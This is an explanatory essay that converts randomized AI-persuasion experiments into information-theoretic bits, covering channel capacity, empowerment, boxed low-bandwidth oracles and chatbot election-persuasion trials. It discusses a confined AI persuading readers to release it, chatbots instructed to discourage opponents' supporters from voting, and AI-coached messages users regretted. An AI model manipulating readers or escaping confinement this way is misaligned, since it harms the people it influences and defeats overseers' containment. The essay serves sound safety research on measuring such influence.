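# What randomized experiments on AI persuasion and advice reveal about the capacity of text to steer human action

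## Treating an AI's text as a channel into human action

The text-to-action channel is the way an AI system's writing affects what its human readers believe and do. A system that only produces text cannot sign a petition or make a donation, but its readers can, and some may do so because of what they read. This channel matters to AI safety because it remains even when engineers have blocked every other way for the system to act. An AI with no internet access or robot body still has readers. How much could such a system influence the world through them?

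Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, list experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which short dialogues with chatbots changed people's attitudes to policies, preferences for political candidates and belief in conspiracy theories. The results are in units that are hard to compare, such as points on an opinion scale or the share of people who sign something. Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948, provides a common unit, the bit. Persuasion researchers do not normally report results in bits, so a figure in bits must be converted from the published averages, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions used in the conversion.

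### Bits, mutual information and capacity

Suppose an AI can send one of two messages, "take the train" or "take the bus", and its reader then takes one or the other. Before the reader sets off, an observer is unsure which it will be. Entropy measures that uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the reader's choice and p(y) is the probability of each option. Two equally likely options have an entropy of one bit, and four equally likely options have two bits. If the reader takes the train nine times in ten whatever happens, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the observer can already guess the choice fairly reliably.

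Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears when the observer learns the message X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the message is known. If a reader follows the message three times in four and the AI sends each message half the time, train and bus are equally likely overall, so H(Y) is one bit. An observer who knows the message faces odds of three to one, which have an entropy of 0.81 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.19 bits. It would be one bit if the reader always complied and zero if the reader ignored the message.

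The figure depends on the sender's habits as well as on the reader. If the AI sends "take the train" nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to 0.07 bits. If it sends nothing else, the mutual information is zero, although the reader is exactly as suggestible as before. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing messages, while the reader's pattern of response stays fixed:

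C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions p(x)

In the example, the even mix is the best one, so the capacity is 0.19 bits. This is low even though the messages move the reader's chance of taking the train from 25% to 75%, because capacity measures how much a sender can transmit reliably over many uses. In the long run, reliably sending one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, takes more than five such readers.

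A measurement in bits also doesn't show whether readers do what the AI's text says or the opposite. If a reader always did the opposite, the channel would still carry a full bit, because the message would still determine the action.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, used channel capacity to measure how much control an agent has. They treated the agent's possible actions as the messages sent and the later state of its sensors as the signal received, and called the capacity of this channel empowerment. It is zero when the agent's actions make no difference to what it later senses. Later writers often use the state of the world in place of the state of the agent's sensors. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define empowerment as the capacity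 of the channel from an agent's actions to future states. This definition suits persuasion experiments better because a researcher records the outcome and the AI may never learn of it.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, illustrate this with an agent in a grid maze that can step in four directions or stay put. Five moves give it 3,125 possible sequences, or 11.6 bits of choice. On a grid without walls, though, those sequences end on only 61 different squares, so the empowerment is 5.9 bits. Many different essays probably lead to the same result too.

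Empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it wants or actually does. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have even with no bottle to open. The maximum in the formula runs over message choices the agent may never make. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it a way to score a situation, not a model of behavior. So two AIs with the same possible outputs and the same readers have the same empowerment through those readers, even if one is a dutiful assistant and the other is trying to manipulate them.

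This makes the measure useful for bounding a risk but rather poor at describing one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that a channel can have high capacity even when all of its influence is over things irrelevant to anyone's goals. An AI that could reliably determine which of a thousand greetings its reader used next would score about ten bits, far more than an AI that could sway a single vote.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as the extent to which its observations can shape its actions, and proves that this equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. For a person reading an AI's text, the AI is part of that environment. The channel's measured capacity therefore depends on the readers as much as on the AI, and it can change when the readers do, even if the model stays the same.

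### Oracles with a limited list of answers

Safety researchers were counting the bits in an AI's output before there were persuasive chatbots to test. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The idea was to benefit from a very capable system without letting it act directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that even if the confinement is perfect, the oracle's answers might persuade someone to let it out.

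One of their two remedies is the low-bandwidth oracle. Its designers list the permitted answers after checking that none could lead to the system's escape, and the oracle can only pick from the list. The extreme version answers only yes or no. For more general questions, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

The limit holds only under further conditions. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each, but if they cannot check the first half before they read the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that each oracle's reward depend only on its next answer. Otherwise a single oracle could spread a harmful message over many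 harmless-looking replies.

A short answer can also help bring about what it predicts, even if nobody is deceived. In a simulation that Armstrong and O'Rourke built for their other design, an oracle forecasts company profits that depend partly on the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earns 7.8 once the public has read a forecast of 6.

A list of permitted answers limits how much an AI's text can influence an outcome, since the mutual information between the two can't exceed the entropy of the message. It can't exceed the entropy of the outcome either. If the reader of a ten-bit answer only decides whether to fund a project, the answer can convey at most one bit to that decision. Today's chatbots write replies hundreds of words long, so the message's entropy is hardly a constraint, and nearly everything depends on how readers respond. (Reading speed and response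 rates also set limits.) Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that it was unclear how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. The evidence they cited was a set of informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it. The oracle player won surprisingly often, but a handful of games between volunteers can't supply the probabilities needed to calculate an AI's influence.

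### Why the message has to be set from outside

Records of ordinary use are one place to look for those probabilities. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases in which the exchange might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the severe categories, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study also found a cluster of about 50 cases in which users had sent messages, for instance to partners or relatives, that the AI had drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it immediately. The study captures real behavior with real stakes, which few experiments can do, but it cannot establish how often the text changed what users did. Sharma and colleagues say that single conversations seldom reveal whether people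 act on advice, and they list randomized trials among the work still to be done.

More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Imagine that half of the people who ask an assistant about their jobs have already decided to resign. They ask for a resignation letter and get one, while the others ask for and get advice on negotiating a raise. Everyone in the first group resigns and no one in the second does. In the logs, the AI's text predicts resignation perfectly, with one full bit of mutual information between them. Yet if someone had swapped the replies, the same people would have resigned. The monograph *Directed Information* (2026) gives an abstract version of this case, in which one hidden variable determines both X and Y, so X predicts Y without error, but forcing X to take another value does not change Y.

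In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of an outcome among people who happened to receive message x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when someone sets the message to x from outside. Klyubin and colleagues note that mutual information is symmetric and so carries no causal meaning by itself, whereas capacity assumes complete control over the input. Capacity therefore has to be calculated from P(Y | do(X = x)). The two probabilities differ more in conversation, because users shape the AI's text at every turn. *Directed Information* shows how to split the mutual information between two streams of messages into a forward part and a backward part, but even a careful split by timing goes wrong if an unseen trait of the user drives both streams.

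Under random assignment, nothing about a person can influence which message they get, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance. The share of each group that goes on to act therefore directly estimates P(Y | do(X = x)). A table of these shares, with one row per message, is the channel. The researchers don't have to send the messages in the best proportions, because a standard algorithm can find those proportions afterwards.

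### The vocabulary of experiments

The groups in such an experiment are called arms. People in the control arm get no persuasive message; usually they chat with the same AI about something neutral. The treatment effect is the average outcome in a treated arm minus the average in the control arm. Researchers report it in percentage points (points on a 0 to 100 scale, or the difference between two percentages) or in standard deviations, dividing the difference by the spread of the outcome among people. Preregistration means publishing the outcomes to be measured and the analysis plan before collecting the data, so that nobody can choose the most flattering result afterwards. This matters more than usual here because capacity is a maximum, and picking the best of many noisy results overstates it.

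Between August 2023 and April 2024, Foote and colleagues invited Reddit users who had posted toxic comments to talk with chatbots built on OpenAI's models of the time, and 893 people took part. About a fifth of those who chatted reflected on their own conduct to some degree, and some expressed remorse. But in the following month, the team found no significant difference in toxic behavior from the control group, whose members had agreed to take part but never got a chat. The result does not rule out a small effect, but it shows that without a control group, promising transcripts can wrongly suggest that a chatbot changed people's behavior. The team found a likely reason for the discrepancy, which is that the users who had been most hostile beforehand were less likely to have a good conversation.

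In experiments with live conversation, researchers randomize the chatbot's prompt, and the words that follow depend partly on the participant. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so two people in the same arm have quite different conversations. Without further assumptions, the experiment identifies the effect of assigning the prompt, not the effect of rudeness or of any particular sentence. The channel's input is therefore the prompt, and an experiment with two prompts can reveal at most one bit, however varied the conversations were.

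An average treatment effect can also miss influence that depends on knowing the reader. Suppose half of all readers follow a message and the other half do the opposite. The average treatment effect is then zero. The mutual information between message and action is also zero for a sender who cannot tell the two groups apart, but it is one bit for a sender who can. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that knowing the channel's state can raise average empowerment and never lowers it. An AI that has talked with someone for months may therefore have more influence over that person than one would estimate from an average across strangers.

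Apart from sampling error, an experiment gives a lower bound on the capacity of an AI's text to steer human action. Researchers randomly assign only a few messages, prompts or strategies out of the enormous number possible, and an untested one may work better. They also record coarse outcomes, often one answer on a scale or one yes-or-no act, while the same text may have changed many other things they didn't measure. Both limitations make the measured capacity too low. Most experiments also track outcomes only briefly, which is harder to correct for. An effect recorded minutes after a conversation may fade by the next month or lead to further actions, so the lower bound applies only to the period measured.

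## How a treatment effect converts into bits

Papers on persuasion usually report an average for each arm, such as the share of people who signed a petition. Those averages are enough to estimate mutual information, given assumptions about how often the AI sends each message and how much people's answers vary.

### Two messages and a yes-or-no outcome

Suppose researchers show half of their participants one message and the other half a different one, then ask everyone to sign a petition. A share p0 sign after the first message and a share p1 after the second. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the entropy of a yes-or-no act with probability p, and let p̄ = (p0 + p1)/2 be the mean rate. The mutual information is the observer's uncertainty before learning the message minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

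I = H(p̄) − ½[H(p0) + H(p1)]

With rates of 40% and 60%, the mean is 50% and H(p̄) is one bit. H(0.4) and H(0.6) are both 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is 0.029 bits. This is a binary symmetric channel (Polyanskiy and Wu, *Information Theory*, 2023) that flips each yes or no 40% of the time. A sender would need about 35 such readers for each bit it wanted to send reliably, even though a 20-point gap is a big effect for a campaign.

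The formula assumes an even mix of messages, whereas capacity is defined by the best mix, but the difference is small. Abbe and Pulikkoonattu (2010), in *Universal A Posteriori Metrics Game*, cite a proof that the even mix achieves at least 94.2% of capacity on any channel with two inputs. The gap is largest when one message never produces the act and the other seldom does. If nobody signs after the first message and 10% sign after the second, the even mix gives 0.052 bits and the best mix 0.055, with the AI sending the effective message about 37% of the time. *No input symbol should occur more frequently than 1-1/e* shows that the 2012 paper's limit on the use of either message is about 63% when there are two messages and two outcomes.

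When the gap d = p1 − p0 is small, a simpler formula works:

I ≈ d² / (8 p̄(1 − p̄) ln 2)

It comes from a second way of writing mutual information, as the average divergence between the outcomes after each message and the outcomes overall. Divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two distributions that are close together, *Linear Information Coupling Problems* (2012) gives the approximation: square the change in each probability, divide by the probability itself, add up the results and halve the total. Each message moves the chance of signing by d/2 from the mean, and the chance of not signing by the same amount the other way. The divergence is therefore

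½ (d/2)² [1/p̄ + 1/(1 − p̄)] = d² / (8 p̄(1 − p̄))

This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns nats into bits.

| Share acting after each message | Gap in points | Exact bits | Small-gap formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 2 | 0.00029 | 0.00029 |
| 45% and 55% | 10 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 25% and 75% | 50 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
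| 1% and 3% | 2 | 0.0038 | 0.0037 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 | 0.052 | 0.038 |
| 0% and 100% | 100 | 1 | 0.72 |

The approximation is accurate unless the gap is very large or one of the rates is close to zero. In the table, a two-point gap between 1% and 3% converts to about 13 times as many bits as one between 49% and 51%, because outcomes vary less when hardly anyone signs in either group.

### Outcomes on a scale

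Many experiments ask for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the effect in standard deviations. Guo, Shamai and Verdú analyze a signal mixed with Gaussian noise in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*. If the signal is weak, the mutual information in nats is approximately half the ratio of the signal's variance to the noise's variance, whatever the shape of the signal's distribution.

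In an experiment, the signal is the message's effect on the average answer and the noise is the variation among people who got the same message. With two equally common messages and an effect of d standard deviations, the arms sit d/2 above and d/2 below the middle. The variance of the signal is d²/4, half of that is d²/8, and in bits

I ≈ d² / (8 ln 2) ≈ 0.18 d²

An effect of 0.2 SD gives 0.0072 bits and one of 0.4 SD gives 0.029. The formula somewhat overestimates the bits for large effects. At 1 SD it gives 0.18 bits, while the exact figure is about 0.16. It is the same formula as the one for yes-or-no outcomes, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is √(p̄(1 − p̄)). For example, a gap of 20 percentage points centered on 50% is an effect of 0.4 SD.

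Answers on real opinion scales rarely follow a bell curve, since people bunch at the ends and in the middle. For small effects, the formula still gives a lower bound, because any other shape with the same averages and spread yields at least as many bits. A bigger problem is that the formula measures only shifts in the average. If a message moves half its readers up the scale and half down by the same amount, the wider spread of answers carries information, but the formula returns zero. Researchers would have to publish the full distribution of answers in each arm for others to detect this.

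The result of Guo and colleagues also covers experiments with many messages. If τ is the standard deviation of the messages' true average effects, in units of the noise, then

I ≈ τ² / (2 ln 2)

for a sender who uses all of them equally often. A sender who wants to transmit as much as possible would do something else. The variance of the signal is greatest when the AI sends only the two most extreme messages, each half the time, and that brings back the two-message formula with d as the gap between them. So when all the effects are weak and there is one outcome, capacity depends almost entirely on the distance between the most and least effective messages. A hundred more messages in between would add nothing.

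### How the design changes the figure

Bits grow with the square of the effect, so converting to bits makes small effects look tiny and increases their relative uncertainty. For example, a study might find a gap of 5 points around a mean rate of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 9 points. The central estimate converts to 0.0018 bits and the ends of the interval to 0.00007 and 0.0058 bits, so a ninefold range in points becomes an 81-fold range in bits.

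The choice of comparison matters just as much. Say support for a policy is 50% in the control arm, after a neutral chat, and 60% after an argument in its favor. That 10-point gap converts to 0.0073 bits. If an argument against the policy would have lowered support to 40%, comparing the two arguments would have given a gap of 20 points and 0.029 bits. The bits quadruple when the gap doubles, even though the AI is no more persuasive. Adding the neutral chat as a third option wouldn't let the sender convey more bits, because its result lies midway between the other two.

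An experiment with a control arm and a single direction of argument doesn't show whether the opposite argument would work equally well. If the opposite argument moved people only half as far, to 45%, the gap would be 15 points and the figure would be 0.016 bits. Quadrupling a published result therefore assumes that both arguments are equally effective. Without that assumption, the data support the message-against-control figure, since the AI can also choose to stay neutral.

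Much of the noise in these experiments comes from opinions people already held. Suppose half the participants already favor the petition's cause, and 70% of them sign after the first message and 90% after the second. Among the other half, 10% sign after the first message and 30% after the second. The overall rates are then 40% and 60%, a difference worth 0.029 bits. Within each group, the same 20-point gap is worth 0.047 bits, because knowing someone's prior view makes it easier to predict whether they will sign and to see what the message contributed.

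Random assignment guarantees that taking prior views into account never lowers the true figure. Let Z be the prior view. The chain rule in Polyanskiy and Wu's book splits the information that X carries about Y and Z together in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

Random assignment makes the message independent of the prior view, so I(X; Z) is zero. Mutual information can't be negative, so I(X; Y | Z) must be at least as large as I(X; Y). Polyanskiy and Wu warn that conditioning can lower mutual information in other situations. If Z were an exact copy of Y, for instance, I(X; Y | Z) would be zero. Researchers therefore have to record Z before the message arrives, which rules out questions such as "how convincing did you find this?"

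On a continuous scale, if answers before and after treatment have a correlation of r, conditioning on the earlier answers multiplies the bits by about 1/(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.8, an effect of 0.2 SD rises from 0.0072 to 0.020 bits. Comparisons between studies can therefore mislead, because some researchers divide an effect by the full spread of opinions and others by the smaller spread that remains after adjusting for earlier answers. This choice can change the result in bits almost threefold.

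In this calculation, only the person recording the outcome needs to know readers' prior views, because the AI uses the same mix of messages for everyone. An AI that also knew those views could tailor its messages. Salge and colleagues' rule implies that even coarse knowledge, such as a reader's party, never lowers the AI's average empowerment, though tailoring gains little if every reader responds in the same direction by the same amount.

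### Why the true figure is a lower bound

The ways of choosing messages include those that use only the two texts the researchers tried, so the maximum over everything the AI could write is at least as large as the maximum over those two.

A similar argument applies to outcomes, and it rests on the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof uses the chain rule again. Once Y is known, Z adds no information about X, so I(X; Y, Z) equals I(X; Y). I(X; Y, Z) also equals I(X; Z) plus a term that can't be negative. So a summary of a reader's opinion can't contain more information about the message than the opinion itself. Sorting answers from 0 to 100 into "agree" and "disagree" can lower the number of bits or leave it unchanged.

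*Low SNR Asymptotic Rates of Vector Channels with One-Bit Outputs*, a 2017 engineering paper, reports that receivers that keep only the sign of a weak signal lose a factor of π/2 in signal power. By the same factor, cutting a bell-shaped opinion scale at the middle preserves about 64% of the information about a small effect. An effect of 0.4 SD carries about 0.028 bits on the full scale. After the cut, it becomes a gap between 42% and 58%, which carries 0.018 bits.

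Cutting far from the middle costs much more. Imagine an act that people perform only if their inclination is two standard deviations above average. The same 0.4 SD shift would raise the share who act from 1.4% to 3.6%, and only about an eighth of the information would survive. A demanding act such as donating could therefore show few bits even if the text changed many people's inclinations. (The table's result for 1% and 3% is consistent with this. A given gap is worth more near zero, but a given shift in inclination produces a much smaller gap there.)

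The entropy of the outcome also caps the information at one bit for a yes-or-no act and at log₂(101), about 6.7 bits, for a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100. Reaching 6.7 bits would take at least 101 messages, each reliably producing a different score. With only two messages, the limit is one bit, however fine the scale. In practice, noise keeps results far below these limits. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 10 points is an effect of 0.4 SD and carries less than a thirtieth of a bit.

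Measuring more outcomes can raise the measured number of bits. Suppose an AI could write one text that argued for or against each of 20 unrelated policies, with the side chosen separately for each, and that 60% of readers supported a policy when the text argued for it and 40% when it argued against. If readers' answers about the 20 policies were independent, the text would carry 20 × 0.029 = 0.58 bits. An experiment that recorded only one answer would miss 95% of this information.

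With a written essay, the prompt affects the text, the text affects the reader's belief, and the belief affects the survey answer. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that the first and last steps in such a chain share no more information than the middle two. The information calculated from prompts and answers is therefore a lower bound on how much the text conveys to the reader's belief.

The same argument works for live conversation, where the input is the prompt, if we replace the text with the AI's whole way of replying, including what it would say to each possible remark.

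The argument fails if participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, because the message can then change their answers without changing their beliefs. The answers still carry the calculated number of bits, and ticking a box is a kind of action, but that number is no longer a minimum for the effect on belief.

An effect on stated intentions also doesn't set a minimum for the effect on later action. Suppose 40% of one arm and 60% of the other say they will vote, but in each arm a quarter of those who say they will vote and a quarter of those who say they won't do the opposite. Turnout is then 45% and 55%, so the gap has halved and the information has fallen from 0.029 bits to 0.0072. Polyanskiy and Wu give a general bound on what remains after a step that flips a yes-or-no variable with probability δ. At most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information gets through,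 which is a quarter in this case.

### How sampling error inflates the estimate

The calculation so far uses the true response rates, but researchers have only the rates in their sample. Putting the sample rates into the formula gives what statisticians call the plug-in estimate, which tends to overstate the number of bits.

To see why, suppose half of all readers sign after either of two messages. In an experiment with 500 people per arm, the observed shares will typically differ by about three percentage points by chance. The formula squares this gap, so a chance difference in either direction adds bits. The estimate therefore averages 0.0007 bits, even though the true value is zero.

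Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error. For K messages, M possible outcomes and N people in total, the plug-in estimate is too high on average by about

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With two messages, a yes-or-no outcome and 1,000 people, this comes to the 0.0007 bits given above. That hardly affects a result of 0.029 bits, but it is two and a half times the true figure when the two rates are 49% and 51%.

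Fine scales make the error much worse. In an experiment with 1,000 people, two messages, a scale from 0 to 100 and a true effect of 0.2 SD, the true mutual information is about 0.0072 bits. If an analyst calculates it from counts of how often each of the 101 scores occurs in each arm, the formula gives a bias of 0.072 bits, ten times the true value. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives (K − 1)(M − 1) as the right multiplier when every combination of message and outcome occurs in the data. Survey participants like round numbers, so many combinations may never occur and the bias may be smaller. But even if everyone answered in multiples of ten, leaving 11 possible scores, the bias would be 0.0072 bits, as large as the true value. The analyst can avoid most of the problem by using the two averages and the formula for effects in standard deviations, which requires estimating one difference instead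 of 101 separate frequencies.

Bâ's example involves three age groups of drivers and four classes of insurance claim. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as much. Bâ recommends subtracting the bias in samples of up to 200 and considers it negligible from about 500 onward. That advice is too lenient for weak channels, where even a small bias can be large relative to the signal. At 500 drivers, Bâ's formula still gives a bias of 0.006 nats, more than half of the true value. In persuasion experiments, the signal is often only a few thousandths of a bit.

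Subtracting the bias makes the estimate right on average but doesn't reduce its scatter, and a corrected estimate can even be negative. If the messages have no effect, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with (K − 1)(M − 1) degrees of freedom (Wilks' theorem). Statisticians use the same distribution to test tables of counts. For two messages, a yes-or-no outcome and 1,000 people, any plug-in estimate below 0.0028 bits is compatible with no effect at the usual 5% level. This threshold corresponds to a gap of about six percentage points between the two messages when the mean rate is around 50%.

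A permutation test reaches a similar answer with fewer assumptions. The analyst shuffles the message labels among the participants, so that any link between message and outcome is due to chance, and recalculates the mutual information. Neuroscientists use this method to measure how much a nerve cell's firing reveals about a stimulus or a brain rhythm. In *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms*, the researchers shuffled the labels 100 times and subtracted the average shuffled result as the bias. They counted a cell as informative only if its real figure exceeded the highest shuffled one. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* tested the naive estimate on simulated cells whose true value was known. The estimate was too high, the excess shrank as the sample grew, and shuffled data showed the same trend. In a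 persuasion experiment, the shuffling has to follow the original randomization. If researchers assigned messages separately within each political party, the analyst should shuffle within parties too.

Readers of published papers seldom have the individual data that shuffling needs, but they can correct for the bias with the standard error. The square of an estimated gap is too large, on average, by the square of its standard error. For an estimated effect d̂ with standard error s, both in standard deviations, the corrected conversion is

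I ≈ (d̂² − s²) / (8 ln 2)

In the study with a gap of 5 points and an interval from 1 to 9, the standard error is about 2 points, and the correction lowers the estimate from 0.0018 bits to 0.0015.

None of these corrections is enough when an analyst picks the best messages after seeing the results. Suppose 50 messages all have the same effect, with 50 readers each and a true signing rate of 50%. By chance alone, the most and least successful messages will differ by about 32 points on average. Capacity depends on those two extremes, and a gap of that size converts to more than 0.07 bits. The bias formula, which assumes that the sender uses all 50 messages equally, would remove only 0.014 bits. A safer method uses half of the participants to find the extreme messages and the other half to measure the gap between them. Because the second half played no part in the choice, the selection doesn't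 bias the gap measured in that half.

### The persuasion rate

Economists already have a common unit for comparing persuasion experiments. The persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in 2007 in a study of news media and voting, estimates the percentage of people who change their behavior among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, define it as

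f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would act without any message. When y0 is unknown, yC takes its place.

The formula divides the treatment effect by eT − eC to account for people who never saw the message, and by 1 − y0 to account for people who would have acted anyway. In DellaVigna and Gentzkow's illustration, a mailing raises turnout by just one percentage point, but only 10% of the treatment group receives it and 80% of the population would have voted regardless. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

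For the same mailing, a rise in turnout from 80% to 81% is worth about 0.0001 bits per person in the treatment group. Among the people who received it, turnout would have risen from 80% to 90%, which is worth 0.014 bits. So even a message that persuades half of the people who would not otherwise vote may carry little information about whether a person votes, because most people vote with or without it.

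Two experiments in the survey show the effect of adjusting for exposure. In 1926 Harold Gosnell reported that a card reminding people to register to vote raised registration from 33% to 42%, a persuasion rate of 13.4%. In New Haven in 1998, Alan Gerber and Donald Green sent canvassers door to door, and turnout rose from 44.8% to 47.2%. The canvassers reached only 27% of the households assigned to them, and adjusting for that gives a persuasion rate of 15.6%. The two rates are similar, but the small-gap formula gives 0.006 bits for Gosnell's card and 0.0004 for the canvassing. Neither figure comes from the survey, and both assume an even mix of message and no message. If the canvassing affected only the people it reached, and they would otherwise have voted at about the same rate as everyone else, it also comes to about 0.006 bits per person reached. The adjustment hardly matters in a chatbot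 experiment where nearly every participant reads the text.

The persuasion rate measures how well a message works on the people it could still win over, which is often what matters to a campaign manager. In the New Haven experiment, mailed cards had a persuasion rate of only 1.0%, far below the rate for canvassers who delivered the same content in person. When DellaVigna and Gentzkow can't observe how many people read a message, they assume that everyone did, so their rates for mailings may be too low.

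Unlike the persuasion rate, capacity measures how many different outcomes a sender could reliably select. A message that raises participation from 95% to 100% has a persuasion rate of 100%, and so does one that raises it from zero to 100%. If each message is sent half the time, the first carries 0.025 bits and the second a full bit. The persuasion rate is also defined for one target behavior and one comparison, so it doesn't directly capture the capacity gained from being able to argue either side.

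*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines a causal persuasion rate as the share of people who would act after the message, among those who would not act without it. According to the published abstract, the common formula generally does not estimate this rate and often overstates it. Group averages also can't show how many people a message changed. If it wins over 3% of people and puts off 2%, the treatment and control groups differ by one percentage point, just as they would if it won over 1% and put off nobody.

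*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) separates two versions of the causal rate. The forward version divides the effect by the share who would not have acted without the message. The backward version divides it by the share who acted after exposure, which estimates the share of those acts that the message caused. For Gosnell's card, assuming that everyone read it and it discouraged nobody from acting, the forward rate is 9/67, or 13%, and the backward rate is 9/42, or 21%. Mutual information depends only on the share who act after each message, which random assignment lets researchers measure directly. Calculating it therefore requires no assumption about who would have acted anyway, but the result doesn't identify which individuals the text persuaded.

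## Experiments that set an AI persuader against a control

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same steps. Participants rate an opinion, often on a scale from 0 to 100, and explain in a few sentences why they hold it. Software then randomly assigns each participant to a chatbot that argues for a position or to a control, such as a chat about something neutral. After a few minutes of conversation, everyone rates the opinion again, and the researchers compare the groups.

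They usually estimate the treatment effect with a regression:

second rating = a + b × T + c × first rating

T is 1 for people who got the persuasive chat and 0 for people in the control group, so b is the treatment effect. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise, because people's earlier opinions explain most of the variation in their later ones.

Experiments need a control arm because the difference between a person's first and second ratings can include changes that have nothing to do with the message. In a Canadian experiment, some supporters of Mark Carney put their chance of voting at 100% before talking to a chatbot that encouraged them to vote. Afterward, their average was 1.2 points lower. People at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down, so their average was likely to fall whatever the chatbot wrote. The drop probably doesn't mean that the encouragement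 backfired.

### Chatbots that argue for either candidate

The Canadian result comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), which covers experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants named the policy issue that mattered most to them and discussed it with an AI for three rounds. Half of the Americans named a personal quality, such as integrity, instead. The AI favored one leading candidate for some participants and the opponent for the others, and no group had a neutral chat.

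| Election | Participants | Gap in preference between arms (0–100 scale) | Gap in votes for each candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

The votes are participants' answers when asked whom they would choose if the election were held that day. The gaps for Canada and Poland are for the standard prompt only, which about half of the Canadians and a quarter of the Poles got.

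The US effect was so small that the team could detect it only by controlling for participants' first ratings. The US regression explains 94% of the variation in second ratings, and the first ratings account for nearly all of that. Without the first ratings, the standard error would have been about four times larger, and a gap of 2.9 points would not have been statistically significant.

A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* pointed out in the published review file that someone whose support drops from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. The question about votes helps because people either switch or they don't. After adjustment for earlier voting plans, 48.5% of American participants chose Harris when the AI had favored Trump, and 51.6% did when it had favored her. If a sender used the two chats equally often, the choice of chat would carry 0.0007 bits of information about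 whether someone chose Harris. In Canada, Carney's share was 44.9% after one chat and 53.4% after the other, or 0.005 bits. Lin and colleagues report the shares but not the bit values.

An observer who already knew how each person planned to vote would learn more from the same chats. Those plans account for about 90% of the variation in American vote choices and 80% in Canadian ones. If the chats affected everyone about equally, knowing the plans would raise the American figure roughly tenfold, to 0.007 bits, and the Canadian figure fivefold, to 0.026 bits.

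The team also instructed each chatbot to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting. In the US, encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points for Harris's side and 2.6 for Trump's. The attempts to discourage people had no significant effect.

A smaller experiment by the same team did include a control chatbot. It tested 501 people in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. People with strong views talked either to the control AI or to one that argued against their position. Compared with the control, the arguing AI raised support by 14.8 points among strong opponents of the measure and lowered it by 5.6 points among strong supporters. Everyone else talked to an AI that argued either for or against the measure, and support differed by 22.7 points between those two arms. Because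 nobody in this middle group talked to the control AI, the result doesn't show how much each argument contributed. Although the chats targeted only the ballot measure, they also affected the middle group's views on legalizing drugs in general, which differed by 8.9 points between the arms.

### Chatbots that argue for and against a conspiracy theory

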